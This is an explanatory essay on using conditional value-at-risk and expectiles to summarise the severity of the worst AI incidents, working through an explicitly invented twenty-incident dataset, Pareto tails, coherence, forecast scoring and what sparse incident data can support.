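# Conditional value-at-risk and expectiles as measures of the worst AI incidents, and how far sparse incident data can support them

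## What is the tail of a severity distribution, and why summarise it?

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) and expectiles each describe the severe end of a loss distribution in one number. CVaR is the average size of the worst share of losses, for example the worst 10%. An expectile is a balance point between the losses above it and the losses below it, with extra weight on those above. Both come from finance, insurance and statistics, where a bank or an insurer has to decide how much money to keep in reserve against a range of possible losses. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, use the term "risk measure" for any rule that turns a loss distribution into an amount of capital.

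An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or failure caused or contributed to harm. That harm is the loss, and its size, in dollars, deaths or another stated unit, is the incident's severity. Insurers, regulators and AI developers have reasons to ask how bad the worst incidents get, and the average incident is a poor guide to that.

### How often, and how bad

Suppose one insurer expects ten AI incidents a year at $1 million each, and another expects one $100 million incident every ten years. Both expect to pay $10 million a year. The first can pay its losses out of premiums, while the second may go bankrupt if its incident happens in the third year. The insurers differ only in the frequency of their incidents (how often they happen) and their severity (how bad each one is).

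A severity distribution describes how severe an incident is likely to be, given that one has happened. It doesn't show how often incidents happen, so a tail figure computed from it must be combined with a separate estimate of frequency to work out how much harm to expect in a year.

Some risk models keep only the average severity. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected annual harm from each type of cyberattack as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the expected harm of a success. N × P is the yearly frequency of successful attacks, and h is the mean of a severity distribution. The calculation uses nothing else about that distribution, so the two insurers above would get the same answer.

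Frequency and severity can also move in opposite directions, and some evidence suggests they have for AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an index of incidents involving the most capable AI systems roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of usage grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by about 80% over the period. Yet the worst cases seem to have become more severe. In 2022, the prominent case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025, Google faced a lawsuit over fabricated claims in its AI search results, which allegedly cost a Minnesota solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Trout and colleagues warn that the index data are too noisy, and cover too short a period, for strong conclusions. The evidence on severity is even weaker, because it consists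 of a handful of prominent cases.

### Twenty invented incidents

A small made-up dataset shows what the usual summaries miss. It has 20 incidents, with losses in millions of dollars.

| Loss ($ million) | Number of incidents | Share of incidents at or below this loss | Share of total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 6% |
| 2 | 5 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 2 | 85% | 6% |
| 10 | 1 | 90% | 6% |
| 30 | 1 | 95% | 18% |
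| 100 | 1 | 100% | 59% |

The losses add up to 170, so the mean is 8.5. The median, which separates the milder half of the incidents from the more severe half, is between 1 and 2. The largest incident accounts for 59% of the harm.

No incident in the table had a loss close to the mean of 8.5. Seventeen of the twenty losses were smaller, and the largest was almost twelve times the mean. The mean also depends heavily on a single entry, and would fall to 3.7 without the loss of 100. The median has the opposite fault of ignoring the size of the worst loss. If that loss had been 1,000 instead of 100, the mean would rise to 53.5 but the median would stay the same.

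The standard deviation, which measures spread around the mean, does no better. It is about 22 here, so the range within one standard deviation of the mean runs from −13 to 30, even though harms cannot be negative. Emmer and colleagues point out that variance (the square of the standard deviation) was once the dominant risk measure in finance, although it treats deviations above and below the mean alike.

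A more direct approach is to pick a point far up the list. A quantile is the value that a given share of the incidents do not exceed, and value-at-risk (VaR) is the name that finance gives to a quantile of losses. In symbols, for a loss L and a level p,

VaR at level p = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ p.

The level is the share of incidents that fall below the tail, so at a 90% level the tail is the worst 10%. Eighteen of the twenty invented incidents caused losses of 10 or less, so the 90% VaR is 10 and the tail consists of the losses of 30 and 100. At a 95% level, the VaR is 30.

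VaR marks where the tail begins but does not measure how far it extends. If the loss of 100 were 1,000 instead, the 90% VaR would still be 10. Emmer and colleagues list this among the main criticisms of VaR, and it is a large part of the case for CVaR and expectiles, which both respond to the size of the losses in the tail.

### Heavy tails and the tail index

How much this matters depends on how quickly large losses become rare. In a heavy tail they thin out so slowly that a few incidents can make up much of the total harm. The usual model is a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a large severity x is approximately

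P(X > x) ≈ c·x^(−α),

where c is a constant and α is the tail index. A smaller α means a heavier tail. One way to get a feel for α is to take all the incidents above some high severity and ask what share of them are more than twice that bad. The answer is 2^(−α), which is one in eight when α is 3 and one in two when α is 1. Under a power law the answer is the same whether the starting point is $10 million or $10 billion.

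The simplest power law is the Pareto distribution, which Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, write as P(X ≤ x) = 1 − (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible loss. To find the VaR at level p, set this probability equal to p. Then (m/x)^α = 1 − p, and solving for x gives

VaR at level p = m(1 − p)^(−1/α).

When m is $1 million, α is 1.5 and the level is 99%, that is $1 million × 0.01^(−1/1.5), or about $22 million. The table gives results for four values of α with the same m.

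| α | 90% VaR ($ million) | 99% VaR ($ million) | 99.9% VaR ($ million) | Mean ($ million) | Variance | Share of harm from the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 10 | 1.5 | Finite | 22% |
| 2 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 2 | Infinite | 32% |
| 1.5 | 4.6 | 22 | 100 | 3 | Infinite | 46% |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Infinite | Infinite | Tends to 100% |

Each extra nine in the level multiplies the VaR by the same factor, about 2.2 when α is 3 and 10 when α is 1. In an exponential distribution, whose tail is not heavy, each extra nine only adds a fixed amount. The variance is infinite once α is 2 or less, and the mean is infinite once α is 1 or less. The last column uses a formula from Newman (2005), in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*: the worst fraction P of incidents holds a share P^((α−1)/α) of the total. (Newman's own exponent is larger by one, because it describes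 the density and not the chance of exceeding x.)

A distribution can have an infinite mean even though any list of real losses has a finite average. Newman explains this by imagining that the sampling is repeated many times. Each sample has a finite average, but the averages vary widely and are occasionally enormous, so the average from one sample is not a reliable guide to the next. One such distribution, a Pareto distribution with an α of 1, is easy to produce by dividing 1 by a number picked at random between 0 and 1.

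There is only so much money in the world, and only so many people, so no real severity distribution can have an infinite mean. Chen and Wang accept this, but argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better anyway, and that capping the losses can give varying or misleading results. For example, if a Pareto distribution with an α of 0.7 and a smallest loss of $1 million is capped, its mean is finite but depends mostly on where the cap is put. The mean is about $16 million if the distribution stops at $1 billion, and about $145 million if it stops at $1 trillion.

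An α of 0.7 is in line with published estimates for some kinds of loss. Chen and Wang collect estimates between 0.6 and 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents and nuclear power accidents, and between 0.6 and 1.5 for earthquakes. A Swiss solvency document uses default values between 1 and 2 for major damage insurance. None of these figures are for AI incidents, though cyber losses are fairly closely related. Not every lopsided distribution follows a power law. Newman notes that few real distributions follow one over their whole range, and that the distribution of forest fire sizes, for example, may follow one only up to a point and then fall off faster.

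Heavy tails also affect how to read the lawsuits that Trout and colleagues cite. Newman shows that the expected size of the largest of n losses grows roughly as n^(1/α). With an α of 1.5, four times as many incidents should produce a record about two and a half times as large, even if the severity distribution has not changed. The incident index roughly quadrupled over two years, so some of the apparent growth in the worst AI incidents could come from their number alone. The severity distribution may also have changed, and Trout and colleagues give a plausible reason, which is that people now use AI for more consequential things.

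### Who would use a tail figure

Insurers would use a summary of the tail to decide how much capital to hold, and from that what premium to charge and what limit to put on a policy. An insurer that kept $10 million ready for each of the twenty invented incidents would cover eighteen in full and fall $90 million short on the worst. Trout and colleagues explain that, for the same expected loss, more variable losses require a much larger capital buffer. If the tail is heavy enough, even diversification fails, because each new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium to pay for one.

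Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the AI developer Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, argues that it should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

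Regulators decide where to set a threshold and what to require of a developer whose system crosses it. California's SB 53, a law on large AI developers, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models) will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (California, 2025). A regulator could use a tail figure to estimate how far the worst incidents are likely to exceed this severity threshold.

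A summary of the tail would also describe risk by both severity and likelihood, which current safety policies mostly fail to do. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), safety-critical industries use severity and likelihood to judge whether a risk is acceptable, whereas frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds as a proxy. These thresholds are levels of model performance that trigger extra safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' published policies, says they should state the most risk they will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. It gives only partial credit for defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, partly because "thousands" is too vague.

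Anterola and colleagues propose that regulators use expected harm instead. Its advantages are that it can be added up across different types of attack and already accounts for frequency. But a threshold on expected annual harm treats a thousand incidents of $1 million the same as one incident of $1 billion, whereas SB 53 distinguishes between them. A regulator who cares about single catastrophes needs some measure of the tail alongside the mean.

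Developers use a tail summary differently, to compare models or safeguards. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, describes how adding AI to a process can lower the average error while introducing a small chance of catastrophic failure. In one example, a robotic warehouse picker usually behaves like ordinary automation, but with a small probability ε its result comes from a separate, heavy-tailed distribution. If ε is small enough, a developer who compares only averages will prefer the AI system even though its worst failures are more severe.

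Some test developers already report tail figures for this reason. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harms from language models, compares models' safety mainly by their average risk score on the worst 5% of test prompts. Because researchers chose the prompts, these scores can be used to rank models but not to estimate how much harm a model will do in the world. They may also miss the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in real use would include about a hundred.

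Whether any of these users should rely on a CVaR or an expectile for AI incidents depends on whether the measures suit AI harms and whether the available data can support the estimates. Both measures work by averaging, so they need severities on a scale where a harm of 10 is ten times a harm of 1, and it is far from clear that a wrongful death and a deleted database belong on one such scale. As for the data, *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of how to insure AI agents, had to take its severities from scenarios because systematic records of insurance claims for such agents do not yet exist. Even a complete record can contain very few losses in the tail. In the list of twenty incidents, only two losses are above the 90% VaR.

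## What does conditional value-at-risk measure?

In the list of twenty incidents, the worst 10% are the losses of 30 and 100, so the 90% CVaR is their average, 65. The VaR at the same level is 10. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, describe VaR as roughly the least that a bank loses in its worst 10% of cases, and CVaR as its average loss in those cases. They find it strange that risk managers usually ask about the minimum loss.

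CVaR has several other names, including mean shortfall and tail VaR, and some writers have used these for slightly different quantities. The most common name is expected shortfall. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, proved that expected shortfall, as they define it, is the same as CVaR.

### Averaging the quantiles

The general definition averages the VaR over every level above the chosen one:

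CVaR at level p = 1/(1 − p) × ∫ (VaR at level u) du, with u running from p to 1.

The integral adds up the VaRs at levels from p to 1, and dividing by the width of that range, 1 − p, gives their average. For the twenty incidents, the VaR is 30 at levels above 90% up to 95%, and 100 at levels above 95%. Each value covers half of the range, so the average is again 65.

If losses vary continuously, this is the same as averaging all the losses above the VaR. A list of incidents needs more care, because the cut-off can fall in the middle of an observation. At a 92% level, the tail is the worst 8% of twenty incidents, or 1.6 incidents. CVaR counts the loss of 100 in full and six-tenths of the loss of 30, so it is (100 + 0.6 × 30)/1.6 = 73.75. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, describe this as splitting an atom, where an atom is a single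 value that has a positive probability. Their formula for a list is

CVaR = [(F − p) × VaR + sum of (probability × loss) for losses above the VaR]/(1 − p),

where F is the share of incidents at or below the VaR. Here that is (0.03 × 30 + 0.05 × 100)/0.08, which is also 73.75.

Two shortcuts avoid the splitting. Averaging only the losses above the VaR of 30 would give 100, and averaging the losses at or above it would give 65. These shortcuts can give badly wrong results when someone adds risks together, as an example below shows.

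### The minimisation formula

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way to calculate CVaR without finding the VaR first. They assumed continuous losses, and their 2002 paper extended the result to any loss distribution with a finite mean:

CVaR at level p = the minimum over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/(1 − p) }.

L is the loss from an incident, p is the level, and t is a trial cut-off that can take any value. The term max(L − t, 0) is the amount by which a loss exceeds the cut-off, or zero if it doesn't, and E is the average over all incidents. The CVaR is the smallest value of the whole expression. The VaR is the t that gives this value, or the lowest such t if there are several.

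To see why this works, imagine an insurer that sets aside t dollars for an incident and pays a penalty of 1/(1 − p) dollars, or $10 at a 90% level, for each dollar of expected loss beyond t. Setting aside one more dollar costs $1 and saves $10 times the chance that the loss exceeds t. The insurer therefore keeps adding money until that chance falls to 10%, which happens at the VaR. At that point the penalty equals the average amount by which the worst 10% of losses exceed the VaR, so adding the VaR gives the average size of those losses.

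For the twenty incidents at a 90% level, the calculation looks like this (in millions of dollars):

| Trial cut-off t | Average excess over t | t + 10 × average excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | 85 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 67.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 65 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 65 |
| 30 | 3.5 | 65 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 75 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

The minimum is 65, and every cut-off from 10 to 30 attains it. The lowest of these is 10, which is the VaR.

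For a list this short, it is easier to average the two worst losses directly. The formula is more useful for choosing among many options, such as the possible settings of a safeguard. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that searching over the settings and t together finds the setting with the lowest CVaR, without calculating CVaR separately for each. If the losses in each scenario depend linearly on the settings, the search becomes a linear program, a standard type of problem that software can solve at large scale. VaR has no such shortcut, and a search for the lowest VaR can get stuck at a setting that is better than similar settings but not the best overall.

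### Adding risks together

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four conditions that a risk measure should meet, and called a measure that meets them all coherent. In terms of losses, the conditions are:

- Monotonicity: if one system's loss is never larger than another's, its risk is no higher.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain cost of $1 million to every outcome adds $1 million to the risk.
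- Homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two systems together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

VaR meets all of these except subadditivity. Suppose two AI systems each have a 4% chance of causing a loss of 100 in a given year, and otherwise cause none. (These are annual losses, including years without an incident, so this is not a severity distribution.) At a 95% level, each system alone has a VaR of 0, because the chance of no loss is 96%. If the systems fail independently, the chance that neither fails is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%, which is below 95%, so the VaR of the pair is 100.

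The CVaR of each system is its average loss over its worst 5% of years. Four-fifths of those years have a loss of 100 and the rest have none, so the average is 80. For the pair, both systems fail in 0.16% of years, with a total loss of 200, and the remaining 4.84% of the tail consists of years with a loss of 100. The pair's CVaR is (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100)/0.05 = 103.2, well below 160, the sum of the two systems' separate CVaRs.

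| | 95% VaR | 95% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| One system | 0 | 80 |
| Two systems that fail independently | 100 | 103.2 |
| Two systems that always fail together | 0 | 160 |

The last row covers two products with a shared flaw, so either both fail or neither does. This pair has a VaR of 0, which makes it look safer than the independent pair even though its worst years are worse. CVaR correctly ranks it as riskier, and shows no reduction in risk from pooling losses that always happen together.

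Subadditivity is useful for setting capital requirements. In Acerbi and Tasche's example, each branch of a bank holds enough capital for its own risk, and a regulator would like to conclude that the whole bank has enough. With VaR, that conclusion may be false. Similarly, a developer that reserved the VaR of each independent system would reserve nothing, despite a 7.84% chance of losing at least 100 in a year.

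Their proof that CVaR is subadditive works as follows for a 100-year record of two systems' losses. In the five years when the combined loss was largest, that loss is the sum of what each system lost. Neither system can have lost more in those five years than in its own five worst years, so the average combined loss cannot exceed the sum of the two systems' averages over their own five worst years.

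Observations have to be split because the proof requires every average to cover the same number of years. Without splitting, averaging all losses at or above the VaR gives only 4 for each system alone, because the VaR is 0 and the average includes every year. The same method gives 102 for the independent pair.

### How far CVaR exceeds VaR in a heavy tail

For a Pareto distribution, CVaR is a fixed multiple of VaR. Putting the Pareto formula for VaR, m(1 − u)^(−1/α), into the definition of CVaR, and writing v for 1 − u, gives

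CVaR at level p = m/(1 − p) × ∫ v^(−1/α) dv, with v running from 0 to 1 − p.

When α is above 1, the integral equals (1 − p)^(1 − 1/α)/(1 − 1/α). The result simplifies to

CVaR = m(1 − p)^(−1/α) × α/(α − 1) = VaR × α/(α − 1).

When α is 1 or less, the integral is infinite, and so is the CVaR. The table uses a smallest loss of $1 million.

| α | CVaR ÷ VaR | 99% VaR ($ million) | 99% CVaR ($ million) |
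|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 22 | 65 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 66 | 724 |
| 1 | No finite value | 100 | Infinite |

The multiple doesn't depend on the level. Raising the level from 99% to 99.9% increases the VaR, but the average loss beyond it is still three times the VaR when α is 1.5. This also holds if losses follow a power law only above some severity, as long as the VaR is above that severity.

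In a normal distribution with a mean of zero, which has thinner tails, the 99% CVaR is only about 15% above the 99% VaR, and the gap narrows as the level rises. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that if investment losses are normally distributed and investors require the same expected return, minimising VaR, CVaR or variance usually gives the same portfolio. The choice between VaR and CVaR therefore matters most when the tail is heavy.

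But this is also when CVaR is hardest to estimate. The multiple is 6 when α is 1.2 and 11 when α is 1.1, so a small difference in the tail index makes a large difference to CVaR. When α is below 1, as in the published estimates for cyber losses, CVaR has the same problems as the mean, including its dependence on any cap.

### What the level decides

The level sets how bad an incident must be to count towards the average. Rockafellar and Uryasev give 90%, 95% and 99% as the usual choices. None of these is correct in a statistical sense, and the choice makes a large difference even for the same twenty incidents:

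| Level | Incidents in the tail | VaR ($ million) | CVaR ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 1 | 16 |
| 75% | 5 | 2 | 30 |
| 90% | 2 | 10 | 65 |
| 95% | 1 | 30 | 100 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 100 | 100 |

As the level falls towards zero, CVaR approaches the mean of 8.5. As it rises, CVaR approaches the largest loss in the list and then stays there. With 100 incidents or fewer, a 99% CVaR calculated directly from the list is simply the worst incident on record, and the label "99%" adds nothing. (Sampling error is a problem well before that point.)

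CVaR changes only slightly when the level changes slightly. Moving from 90% to 90.1% raises the VaR of the twenty incidents from 10 to 30, but raises the CVaR only from 65 to about 65.4. Rockafellar and Uryasev call this instability in VaR "distressing", given how much money can depend on the figure.

A regulator could also choose a severity threshold first and derive the CVaR level from it. One of the thresholds in California's law is $1 billion in damage. If 1% of incidents exceeded that amount, the 99% CVaR would be the average damage from those incidents. This threshold has a meaning outside the dataset, but the level would change whenever the share of incidents above $1 billion changed, so CVaRs from different years would describe different shares of incidents.

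### What the average leaves out

CVaR is an average, so it doesn't show how widely the losses in the tail vary. Tail losses of $64 million and $66 million give a CVaR of $65 million, and so do losses of $30 million and $100 million. An insurer with $70 million to spend on each incident could pay both losses in the first pair, but would be $30 million short on the $100 million loss. An extra dollar of loss raises CVaR by the same amount wherever it falls in the tail, so someone who thinks one loss of $100 million is worse than two of $50 million needs the largest losses reported alongside CVaR.

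CVaR also doesn't measure the severity of incidents below the cut-off. If each of the eighteen milder losses rose to 10, the total harm would go from 170 to 310, but the 90% CVaR would still be 65.

Omitting frequency is more serious for AI incidents, because the CVaR of a severity distribution can fall as incidents become more common. Suppose twenty more incidents happen, each with a loss of $1 million. The worst 10% is now four incidents out of forty, with losses of $100 million, $30 million, $10 million and $5 million, and the CVaR falls from $65 million to about $36 million even though total harm has risen. Conversely, a safeguard that prevented the ten mildest of the original incidents would raise the CVaR to $100 million. A developer should therefore check the number of incidents before taking a falling severity CVaR as evidence of safety.

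The usual remedy is to model frequency and severity separately and then combine them. Shevchenko (2010), in *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions*, writes the loss over a year as

Z = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N,

where N is the number of incidents that year and each X is the severity of one of them. The simplest way to find the distribution of Z is by simulation. A computer draws a number of incidents, draws a severity for each one, adds them up, and repeats the process many thousands of times. The CVaR of the simulated totals is the average loss in the worst years, which is closer to what an insurer needs when deciding how much capital to hold.

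The level then refers to years instead of incidents, which can change the CVaR a lot. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of an incident each year, never has more than one, and each loss is drawn from the list of twenty. Its worst 1% of years are those with the worst 10% of incidents, so the yearly 99% CVaR is 65. If the chance of an incident doubles to 20%, the worst 1% of years contain only the worst 5% of incidents, and the yearly CVaR rises to 100. The CVaR of the severity distribution is the same in both cases.

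Shevchenko assumes that severities are independent of each other and of the number of incidents. This is questionable for AI because one flaw in a model that many products use could cause many severe incidents in the same year. A calculation that assumed independence would then understate how severe the worst years are.

### Why bank regulators adopted it, and the objections

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, used to base its requirements for market risk on VaR. Market risk is the risk of losses from changes in market prices. Operational risk, which includes failures of staff and computer systems, has separate rules. In 2016 the committee replaced a 99% VaR with a 97.5% CVaR, under the name expected shortfall, mainly because VaR does not capture the size of losses in the tail. Emmer and colleagues add that many institutions already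 preferred CVaR, particularly for dividing capital between parts of a business, because VaR can violate subadditivity.

The lower level of 97.5% keeps the two requirements similar when losses have thin tails. For a normal distribution, the 97.5% CVaR and the 99% VaR are both about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. For a Pareto distribution, the 97.5% CVaR is about a tenth higher than the 99% VaR when α is 3, and more than 60% higher when α is 1.5. Switching to CVaR therefore raises capital requirements mainly when tails are heavy.

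Some critics deny that a good risk measure must be subadditive. Rau-Bredow (2019), in *Bigger Is Not Always Safer*, argues that bank mergers can create extra risk, for example by increasing a deposit insurance scheme's payouts. *Can a coherent risk measure be too subadditive?* (2008) shows that a subadditive capital rule can let a merged company hold so little capital that the risk of a shortfall rises. It defends VaR, at a suitably chosen level, as the most efficient capital requirement under an additional condition meant to prevent this.

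The two-system example illustrates the concern. Separate companies would hold 80 each, or 160 in total, while a merged company would hold 103.2. If both systems failed, the merged company would be 96.8 short, compared with 40 for the separate companies combined. The merger still reduces the average unpaid loss in this example, from 1.6 a year to about 0.15, because the merged company can cover a single failure in full. The objection is strongest against using CVaR alone to decide how much capital a merged company may release. It is weaker when the aim is only to describe how bad the worst AI incidents are.

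Another objection is that CVaR is too sensitive to individual observations. If the largest of the twenty losses were 1,000 instead of 100, the 90% CVaR would rise from 65 to 515, while the VaR would not change. Emmer and colleagues report a result by Cont and co-authors that subadditivity conflicts with robustness to such changes. They reply that very large losses in finance and insurance are real events rather than errors, and that insurers may measure large claims more accurately than small ones. This is a good defence for claims that an insurer has investigated and paid, but it is weaker for AI incidents, where the largest figures may be allegations, like the losses that the Minnesota solar company claimed in its lawsuit against Google. An error of $10 million in the largest of the twenty losses would change the CVaR by $5 million.

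Forecasts of CVaR are also harder to check against what later happens. VaR is elicitable, meaning that some scoring rule gives the true value the best expected score, but CVaR on its own is not. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (Brehmer, 2017) describes Fissler and Ziegel's proof that such a rule exists for VaR and CVaR together. Emmer and colleagues suggest a more practical approach, approximating CVaR by four quantiles and testing those with existing VaR methods. They conclude that CVaR is a good risk measure despite these difficulties.

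## What is an expectile, and what does it add?

The mean of a set of losses is the number with the smallest average squared distance from them. In 1987 Newey and Powell introduced expectiles by changing one part of that definition. Squared distances to losses above the number get one weight, and squared distances to losses below it get another. For a weight τ between 0 and 1, the expectile of a loss L is the e that minimises

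τ × E[max(L − e, 0)²] + (1 − τ) × E[max(e − L, 0)²].

When τ is 0.5, squared distances above and below the expectile count equally, and the expectile is the mean. When τ is 0.9, squared distances above the expectile count nine times as much as those below, which pulls it up towards the largest losses. Statisticians call τ the level of the expectile, although it isn't a share of incidents like the level of a VaR or CVaR.

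### The balance condition

Raising e slightly makes the first term fall at a rate of 2τ × E[max(L − e, 0)] and the second term rise at a rate of 2(1 − τ) × E[max(e − L, 0)]. At the minimum these rates are equal, so

τ × E[max(L − e, 0)] = (1 − τ) × E[max(e − L, 0)].

The left side contains the average excess of losses over e, and the right side contains the average shortfall below e. Emmer and colleagues point out that this second definition is more general because it needs only a finite mean, while the squared version needs a finite variance.

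For the twenty invented incidents, the 0.9 expectile is $34.6 million. Only the $100 million loss exceeds it, by $65.4 million. The other nineteen losses fall below it by a total of $588 million, nine times as much.

The expectile is also a weighted average, in which each loss above the expectile counts τ/(1 − τ) times. Here that is nine times, so the expectile is (9 × 100 + 70)/(9 + 19) = 34.6. This calculation requires knowing which losses are above the expectile, and a few rounds of trial and error can find them. The first round starts from the mean, 8.5. The losses of 10, 30 and 100 are above it, and counting them nine times gives 29.3. Only 30 and 100 are above 29.3, and counting those two nine times gives 33.6. Only 100 is above 33.6, and counting it nine times gives 34.6, which another round doesn't change.

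An insurer can read the balance condition as a ratio of gains to losses. If it set aside $34.6 million for every incident, it would have an average of $29.4 million left over and $3.3 million unpaid, a ratio of nine to one. *Estimation risk in conditional expectiles* (Fernandes, Henriques and Mendes, 2026) similarly describes an expectile as the capital that makes the expected gain–loss ratio high enough. *Expectile-based hydrological modelling for uncertainty estimation* (Tyralis, Papacharalampous and Khatami, 2023) suggests thinking of an expectile as a quantile based on distance instead of frequency. At least 90% of the incidents are at or below the 90% VaR, whereas incidents below the 0.9 expectile account for 90% of the total distance between that expectile and all the incidents.

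### Equal levels do not mean equal caution

An expectile and a CVaR at the same level can be far apart:

| Level | VaR ($ million) | Expectile ($ million) | CVaR ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 8.5 | 16 |
| 75% | 2 | 17.9 | 30 |
| 90% | 10 | 34.6 | 65 |
| 95% | 30 | 51.8 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 84.5 | 100 |

The expectile equals the 90% CVaR of 65 when τ is about 0.971, and the 90% VaR of 10 when τ is 0.56. These values of τ depend on the distribution. Fernandes and colleagues note that the 1% quantile of a normal distribution corresponds to a τ of about 0.00145. By symmetry, its 99% VaR corresponds to a τ of about 0.99855.

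A regulator who replaced a 90% CVaR with a 0.9 expectile would therefore lower the requirement, perhaps without realising it. Some forecasters avoid this problem by fitting τ to the data. *Realized Tail-Risk Conditional Autoregressive Expectile Models* (2026), which forecasts financial losses, searches for the τ at which the share of past observations beyond the expectile matches the intended quantile level.

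Kuzmenko, Malandii and Uryasev (2023), in *Expectile Risk Quadrangle and Applications*, rearrange the balance condition in a way that explains the gap:

e = mean + (2τ − 1)/(1 − τ) × E[max(L − e, 0)].

At a τ of 0.9 the multiplier is 8, so the expectile is 8.5 + 8 × 3.27 = 34.6. The 90% CVaR similarly equals the VaR plus ten times the average excess over the VaR, or 10 + 10 × 5.5 = 65. Kuzmenko and colleagues also show that an expectile above the mean is a weighted average of the mean and a CVaR, which makes it a compromise between describing all incidents and describing the worst ones. For the twenty incidents, the 0.9 expectile is five-sevenths of the mean of 8.5 plus two-sevenths of the 95% CVaR of 100.

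### Why expectiles are coherent

In the weighted average above, the loss of 100 counted nine times and every other loss counted once. No choice of weights gives an average above 34.6 if no incident can count more than nine times as much as another. For example, counting both 30 and 100 nine times gives 33.6. *A Remark on the Structure of Expectiles* (Delbaen, 2013) shows that, in general, when τ is at least 1/2, the expectile is the highest weighted average possible if no weight is more than τ/(1 − τ) times another.

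Subadditivity follows by the same reasoning as for CVaR, except that we choose weights for the years instead of choosing the worst years. The weights that maximize two systems' average combined loss cannot give either system a higher average loss than the weights that maximize its own, so the expectile of the combined loss cannot exceed the sum of the two expectiles. The other three conditions for coherence hold for every weighted average and still hold for the highest one. When τ is below 1/2, the expectile is instead the lowest possible weighted average, and the expectile of the combined loss can exceed the sum of the two expectiles.

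In the earlier example, each of two systems had a 4% chance of losing 100 in a year. The 95% expectile of each is 44.2. If they fail independently, the expectile of their combined loss is 63.0, well below 88.4, the sum of the two separate expectiles.

Delbaen's result also implies that an expectile can never exceed the CVaR at the same level. A 90% CVaR is the highest weighted average of the incidents when each can have at most ten times its ordinary weight and some can have zero weight. A 0.9 expectile is also a highest weighted average, but each incident can have at most nine times its ordinary weight, and every incident must have some weight. The CVaR therefore allows every weighting that the expectile allows, so its maximum is at least as high.

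### Ranking rival forecasts

The main argument for expectiles is about checking forecasts. If two insurers publish tail figures for next year's AI incidents, a regulator may later want to know whose figure was better. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows how easily such a comparison can go wrong. In a simulation, three forecasters each made 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset's value. A statistician knew the process behind the values and forecast the true mean each day, an optimist always forecast 5, and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error than the statistician (0.96 against 0.97). When Gneiting divided each error by the forecast, the optimist did best. The statistician clearly did best only on squared error, because the mean minimises it on average.

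A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast based on the outcome. A summary is elicitable if, under some scoring rule, only its true value has the lowest expected penalty. Squared error is such a rule for the mean, and the weighted squared error that defines an expectile is such a rule for that expectile. If each of the twenty incidents is equally likely to be the next one, a forecast of 34.6 for the 0.9 expectile has an expected penalty of 287, compared with 402 for a forecast of 8.5 and 416 for a forecast of 65.

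Gneiting proved that no scoring rule does this for CVaR. To see why, consider two AI products:

- The first causes a loss of $10 million every time it fails, so its 90% CVaR is 10.
- The second causes a loss of $20 million in 5% of its failures and no loss in the rest. Half of its worst 10% of failures cost 20 and half cost nothing, so its CVaR is also 10.

If half of all incidents come from each product, 2.5% of incidents have a loss of 20 and 50% have a loss of 10. The mixture's CVaR, the average loss in the worst 10% of incidents, is then 12.5. If a scoring rule gave a forecast of 10 the lowest expected penalty for each product separately, it would also do so for the mixture, because the mixture's expected penalty is the average of the two products' penalties. The forecast with the lowest penalty would then be wrong. Expectiles don't have this problem, because if the same e balances the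 excesses and shortfalls for both products, it balances them for the mixture too.

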